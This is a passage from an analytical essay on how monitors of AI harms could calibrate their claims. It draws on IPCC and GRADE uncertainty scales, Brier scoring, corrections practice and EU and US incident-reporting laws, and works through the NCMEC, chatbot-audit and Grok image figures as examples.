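The monitoring question that Mengesha and colleagues recommend supplies the first three. In *Misinformed about misinformation*, Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw similarly ask researchers to state exactly what kind of content they studied, why they counted it as misleading, and how far the findings apply to other kinds. Medicine already has a standard format, which Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) describe in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*. Its tables give the size of each effect alongside the certainty of the evidence for it.

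The honest entry for an item is often "unknown". The imaginary hotline director who announced that voice-clone fraud had tripled could have said: "Complaints about cloned voices rose from 200 to 600. We advertised on television this year and total calls tripled too, so we can't tell whether the fraud has become more common. We would learn more from a survey of bank customers." That statement takes fifteen seconds to read out, and it would still be accurate if fraud later turned out to have risen or stayed flat.

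There seems to be some demand for claims in this form. Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 AI risk professionals, of whom 80% said they would apply the researchers' method themselves and 95% said they would use other people's results if the work was sound. But 29 of the 44 had already taken part in the project's interviews, so the respondents were probably keener than most risk professionals.

### Two scales of confidence

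The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has to summarise thousands of studies of uneven quality. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales for doing so.

The first is confidence, which has five levels from "very low" to "very high". Authors set the level by judging both whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust and whether agreement is low, medium or high. Confidence is not a probability. Someone can have very high confidence that a coin is fair and still give heads only a 50% chance.

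The second scale is likelihood, which authors use when they can put a probability on an outcome.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Two of the rules would help AI harm monitors in particular. Authors must not write "about as likely as not" when they don't know, because a 50% chance is itself a claim. They must also give a "traceable account" of the evidence behind each judgement, so that a reader who disagrees can find the step they dispute.

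The guidance also matches the precision of a claim to the evidence. Authors who know only the direction of a change give the direction, and those who know the order of magnitude give that. For example, a monitor could say that "AI psychosis" probably affects between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 people a year, but it should not publish a figure such as one in 8,000.

The IPCC's system has its own problems. Critics found that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear, but it has not changed since 2010, according to *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three later IPCC reports. Its likelihood ranges also overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

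Abraham and colleagues want expert panels to declare which phase an AI harm has reached, such as "rapid expansion". But Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and then trust it too much, and suggest that members write down their own estimates before any discussion. An AI panel could publish the spread of those first estimates along with its verdict.

Medicine uses a different system, called GRADE, for claims about the effects of treatments. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* says that more than 100 organisations endorse it. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the wording for each level, and the last column shows that wording adapted to a harm.

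| Certainty | What it means | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very probably similar to the estimate | X increases Y |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate | X likely increases Y |
| Low | The true effect might be markedly different | X may increase Y |
| Very low | The true effect is probably markedly different | We are very uncertain whether X increases Y |

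Evidence from randomised trials starts with a rating of "high", and evidence from observational studies starts with "low". Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies have serious flaws, give imprecise results, contradict each other, or examine people or outcomes other than those in question, or if unpublished findings are probably missing. They can raise it if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if any remaining confounding would have made the effect look smaller.

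The survey of young Americans by Buck and Maheux, for example, found that people at elevated risk of psychosis used chatbots more often. As evidence that chatbots cause psychosis, it would start at "low" because it is observational, and would probably fall to "very low" because early symptoms could have led people to use chatbots. The right wording would be "We are very uncertain whether frequent chatbot use increases the risk of psychosis". The survey is much better evidence that chatbot use and psychosis risk are correlated, which is a different claim and needs its own rating.

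The rating also depends on how much the claim asserts. Guyatt and colleagues discuss trials of steroids for pneumonia, which found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% interval from 6 to 52 fewer. The whole interval shows fewer deaths, so reviewers need not lower their certainty that the drugs save lives. But they have to lower their certainty if the claim is that the drugs prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000, because the interval includes smaller reductions. A monitor can likewise be highly certain that Grok made sexualised images of children and much less certain that it made 23,000.

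Two careful people can give the same evidence different GRADE ratings, as BMJ Best Practice acknowledges. GRADE suits claims that AI caused a harm, while the IPCC's likelihood terms suit forecasts. Both scales are more useful than an adjective such as "alarming", because the organisation has defined each term in advance.

### How readers misread the words

Defining probability terms doesn't ensure that readers understand them. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey. In all 25 samples, their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC had intended. The IPCC uses "very unlikely" to mean a probability below 10%, but members of the public took it to mean 41% on average, according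 to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014).

One group in the survey had access to the IPCC's table of definitions, while another saw the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people read the terms as intended without the numbers in the text, and 40% did with them. Putting numbers beside the words is therefore worth doing, but most people still misread the sentences.

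Definitions also vary between organisations. The NCSC's "highly likely" means roughly 80–90%, while the IPCC's "very likely" means at least 90%. Budescu recommends giving a numerical range every time and letting authors narrow it when their evidence allows.

The words used to express a probability affect more than the number people have in mind. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants for *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one, 481 British residents read a forecast that called an outcome either "unlikely" or "a small possibility".

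| | "Unlikely" | "A small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability that readers inferred | 24% | 19% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Applied the phrase to an outcome no climate model had produced | 60% | 11% |

Readers understood "unlikely" and "a small probability" as similar probabilities, but "unlikely" made them think of reasons why the event would not happen and suggested that scientists disagreed. In a later experiment, "10–33% probability" avoided the impression of disagreement about as well as "a small probability" did. The wording did not affect readers' concern in that experiment, but in another, readers of a temperature forecast were more concerned when it used "a small probability" rather than "unlikely".

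All these experiments concerned climate change, so the results may differ for AI. Still, a monitor that wants people to prepare for a harm with a 5% chance would probably do better to write "a small chance (about 5%)" than "unlikely". The first wording would be just as accurate, and readers would be less likely to take it as a reason to ignore the risk.

### Three headlines rewritten

The table applies the procedure to three well-known figures. The confidence levels are judgements on the IPCC's scale.

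| | Hotline reports | Chatbot audit | Grok's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event counted | Reports to NCMEC with the "Generative AI" box ticked | Answers that repeated a false claim spread by the Pravda network | Realistic images of people in sexual situations or revealing clothing, including swimwear |
| Population and period | Online platforms, January to June 2025 | Ten chatbots, early 2025 | Grok's posts on X, 29 December to 8 January |
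| Denominator | Unknown | Probably 450 test answers | About 4.6 million images |
| Comparison without AI | Unknown | Not tested | Unknown |
| Estimate and range | 485,000 reports, of which at most 105,000 involved AI-generated images | 33% (10–57% for similar claims and prompts) | 3 million (2.7–3.3 million), including 7,000–31,000 of children |
| Confidence | Very high for the reports, very low for the number of AI images | Medium for the test, very low for ordinary use | High for the total, low for children |
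| Who paid | NCMEC, which Amazon helps to fund | NewsGuard, which sells data on misinformation | A campaign group that Elon Musk had sued |
| What would change it | An explanation of each tick | The full prompts, or a sample of real conversations | The original photographs and users' requests |

The range for the audit depends on how independent the answers were. If all 450 were independent, the 95% interval would be 29–38%. But NewsGuard tested only 15 false claims, and chatbots that accept a claim once may accept it repeatedly. In the extreme case where all 30 answers about each claim were the same, the audit would contain only 15 independent results, and the interval would be 10–57%. The correct interval is somewhere between these two. Even the wider one is valid only if the 15 claims were typical of the network's output, and it doesn't apply to ordinary conversations.

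A headline can't hold eight items, so it should keep the event, the number and the qualification that most changes the meaning. The New York Times ran the headline "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". A better one, using facts the newspaper already had, would have been "AI-related child abuse reports jump to 485,000, most of them from Amazon". Readers would then have wondered what was happening at Amazon, as Pfefferkorn did. That July, she described Amazon as a clear outlier in a conference talk that at least two NCMEC staff attended.

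Based on what NCMEC has since published, the headline for all of 2025 could be "Hotline received at least 7,000 reports of AI-generated child abuse images, and possibly hundreds of thousands", which is still worrying.

Axios reported the chatbot audit as "Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds". A calibrated version is "Chatbots repeat Russian falsehoods in a third of stress-test answers", with a second sentence to add that another team found 5% when it asked neutral questions. Readers would still learn that the chatbots often failed in the stress test, which matters because real users also ask leading questions and propagandists ask for help.

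The Grok headline needs the least change. The Center for Countering Digital Hate wrote that "Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children". A more specific headline, and one at least as alarming, would be "Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including thousands that appeared to show children". The article should then explain that the total includes images of people in swimwear and that nobody knows how many of the people shown were real and had not consented.

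### Keeping score

A monitor that gives probabilities can find out later how good they were. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = average of (*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

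Suppose a monitor issues ten warnings, each at 90%, and three come true. Each correct warning adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The score is (3 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.57, much worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Giving each threat a 30% chance would score (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21.

The second forecaster is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a hospital which threats to worry about. A third forecaster gives three of the threats a 70% chance, and two of them happen. The other seven get 10%, and one of those happens. This forecaster scores 0.15, because the Brier score also rewards distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

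Exaggerating a risk or playing it down worsens the expected score under this rule, where lower is better. Someone who believes a threat has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 30%, 0.57 by saying 90%, and 0.25 by saying 10%.

Ten warnings are enough to expose gross overconfidence. If each threat really had a 90% chance of happening, three or fewer of the ten would happen in about one in 110,000 such sets. But this record is too short to tell whether the right figure was 30% or 50%, because with a true chance of 50%, three or fewer would happen 17% of the time.

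The score measures the accuracy of the stated probability, not whether the decision to warn was right, so a monitor that rightly warns of a 5% risk should still record the probability as 5%. Because a warning can prevent the harm it describes, the monitor should forecast what will happen to people who take no precautions, and score that forecast.

Vague warnings can't be scored. The NCSC chief's warning of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents may have been wise, but it gave no probability, size or end date, so almost any outcome would be consistent with it. The agency was more precise when it called a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure with AI-powered malware "highly likely" by 2028. If the NCSC also defines "AI-powered", anyone can score that forecast. Reading "highly likely" as 85% gives a squared error of about 0.02 if the attack happens and 0.72 if it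 doesn't.

Most monitors describe the present and make few forecasts, but they can still score the ranges they publish. If a monitor publishes 90% ranges, about nine in ten should contain the value that later, better evidence supports.

No major AI harm monitor appears to publish a scored record of its past claims. Forecasting websites such as Metaculus publish theirs, so the practice is feasible. A monitor has little to gain from starting alone, because critics would quote its mistakes while its rivals' mistakes went uncounted. Funders could remove that disadvantage by asking every monitor they support to publish one.

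### Corrections, plans and opponents

A correction works only if it reaches the people who believed the original claim. The misreading of Amazon's reports lasted six months, and Pfefferkorn doubted that anyone would have corrected it without Bloomberg's reporters. She drafted two sentences that Amazon could have sent at the start, explaining that the reports came from automated scans of training data, probably included many false positives, and to the company's knowledge involved nothing AI-generated. NCMEC published its own breakdown the following March in a post called "The Work Never Stops", a title that did not indicate a correction.

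A monitor should put the correction at the top of the original page, send it through the same channels as the original claim, and write to anyone who used the figure in a law or press release. It should keep the old figure visible, with the date and reason for the change. Even then, corrections are only a partial remedy. Psychologists have found that people often keep relying on a claim after accepting that it is false.

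Fixing the analysis plan in advance prevents analysts from choosing the definition or outcome that gives the most striking result. An analyst who tests five unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% significance level has a 23% chance of finding at least one effect that isn't there. Juanchich and colleagues registered their plans before each experiment. In one experiment, they expected the wording to change how concerned people were, but it did not. A registered plan makes a result like that harder to leave out.

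Nobody could have registered a plan for Grok's images before the scandal began, but a monitor can adopt standing definitions, such as one that specifies whether swimwear counts as sexualised, and apply them to every new case. A plan doesn't fix a bad definition or a biased sample, but it makes them easier to see.

People who disagree about a study's design can also run a study together, a practice the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted as "adversarial collaboration". NewsGuard and Alyukov's team could agree on a list of false claims, put neutral, leading and malicious questions about each to the same chatbots in the same week, and both grade the answers without knowing which question produced them. They would probably still disagree about what the result meant for ordinary users, because neither has a sample of real conversations. Such studies are also slow, and a chatbot may change before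 the two sides agree on a protocol.

### Money that doesn't depend on the answer

Disclosure lets readers see who paid but doesn't remove the incentive. Under GRADE, reviewers use funding as a clue that evidence may be missing. According to *Core GRADE 4* (2025), they should suspect that unfavourable results went unpublished when the evidence consists of small industry-funded studies.

One remedy is a common fund that AI companies would pay into according to their revenue. An independent board would choose the projects, and researchers would have to publish whatever they found. This would prevent companies from rewarding reassuring results or suppressing worrying ones. Campaign groups and security vendors could take part on the same terms.

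The fund would not remove every bias. Board members have opinions, and researchers who want another grant may still try to make their topic sound important. A government could also abolish the fund, as the cancelled American grants for misinformation research show. Several funders with different interests may be safer than one supposedly neutral funder.

### Access to platform data

Independent funding is of limited use without data. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to let qualified researchers study public data on systemic risks. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can also request internal data. These data could supply the denominators that outsiders usually lack, such as how many people saw each of Grok's images and how many images users later deleted.

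Platforms don't always comply. X, for example, refused the request from Fontana and colleagues. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Such fines may help, but a researcher who waits a year for data on an AI model will often be studying a model people no longer use. The Act was also written for platforms and search engines, so it doesn't automatically cover private conversations with a chatbot.

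### What the reporting laws will reveal

Under mandatory reporting, a harm can enter the record even if no journalist notices it, because the company has to tell the authorities. Several such requirements now exist or are on the way.

| Law | Who reports | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring | Providers and deployers | Probably December 2027 |
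| EU AI Act, high-risk systems inside regulated products | Providers and deployers | Probably August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | 2027 |

In April 2026, Santoro expected the EU's incident reporting rules to take effect in August. But an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed most duties for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products.

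These dates don't make clear when incident reporting will take effect. The duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems is in Article 73, outside the chapter whose duties the amendment postponed. But because it covers only those systems, it will probably have little practical effect until the other rules for them apply. The delay doesn't affect general-purpose models, whose obligations began on 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

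The amendment may make the reports easier to combine. Mengesha and colleagues complained in May that reports would go to different authorities, with nobody responsible for bringing them together. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that the EU's AI Office will now be the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of those built into very large platforms. The office will also receive some of the serious incident reports. Grok on X seems to fall into both categories of system.

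Officials are already using information about incidents. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and that the AI Office gave its Advisory Forum an overview that included incidents. The public will see much less. Mengesha and colleagues found no duty to publish the reports under the EU, California or New York laws. California's emergency services office is due to give the legislature and governor an anonymised summary each year from 2027, which may let outsiders see totals but not check them.

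The American laws also leave out most of the harms that monitors argue about, because they cover only catastrophic damage, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Neither state's reports would include a pensioner who loses her savings to a voice-cloning scam, a schoolgirl depicted in a faked nude or a user whose delusions a chatbot encouraged. The EU defines a serious incident more broadly but still excludes many harms that most people would consider serious.

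None of these reporting duties requires a company to publish how much people use its system, so even a complete public list of incidents would lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate. The EU does require providers of high-risk systems and of the riskiest general-purpose models to monitor their products after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it prescribes no method for analysing the data. Regulators could therefore ask every company for its number of users, conversations and serious incidents each quarter, using common definitions, and publish the totals. Outsiders could then calculate rates that only the companies can know now, without seeing anyone's conversations.
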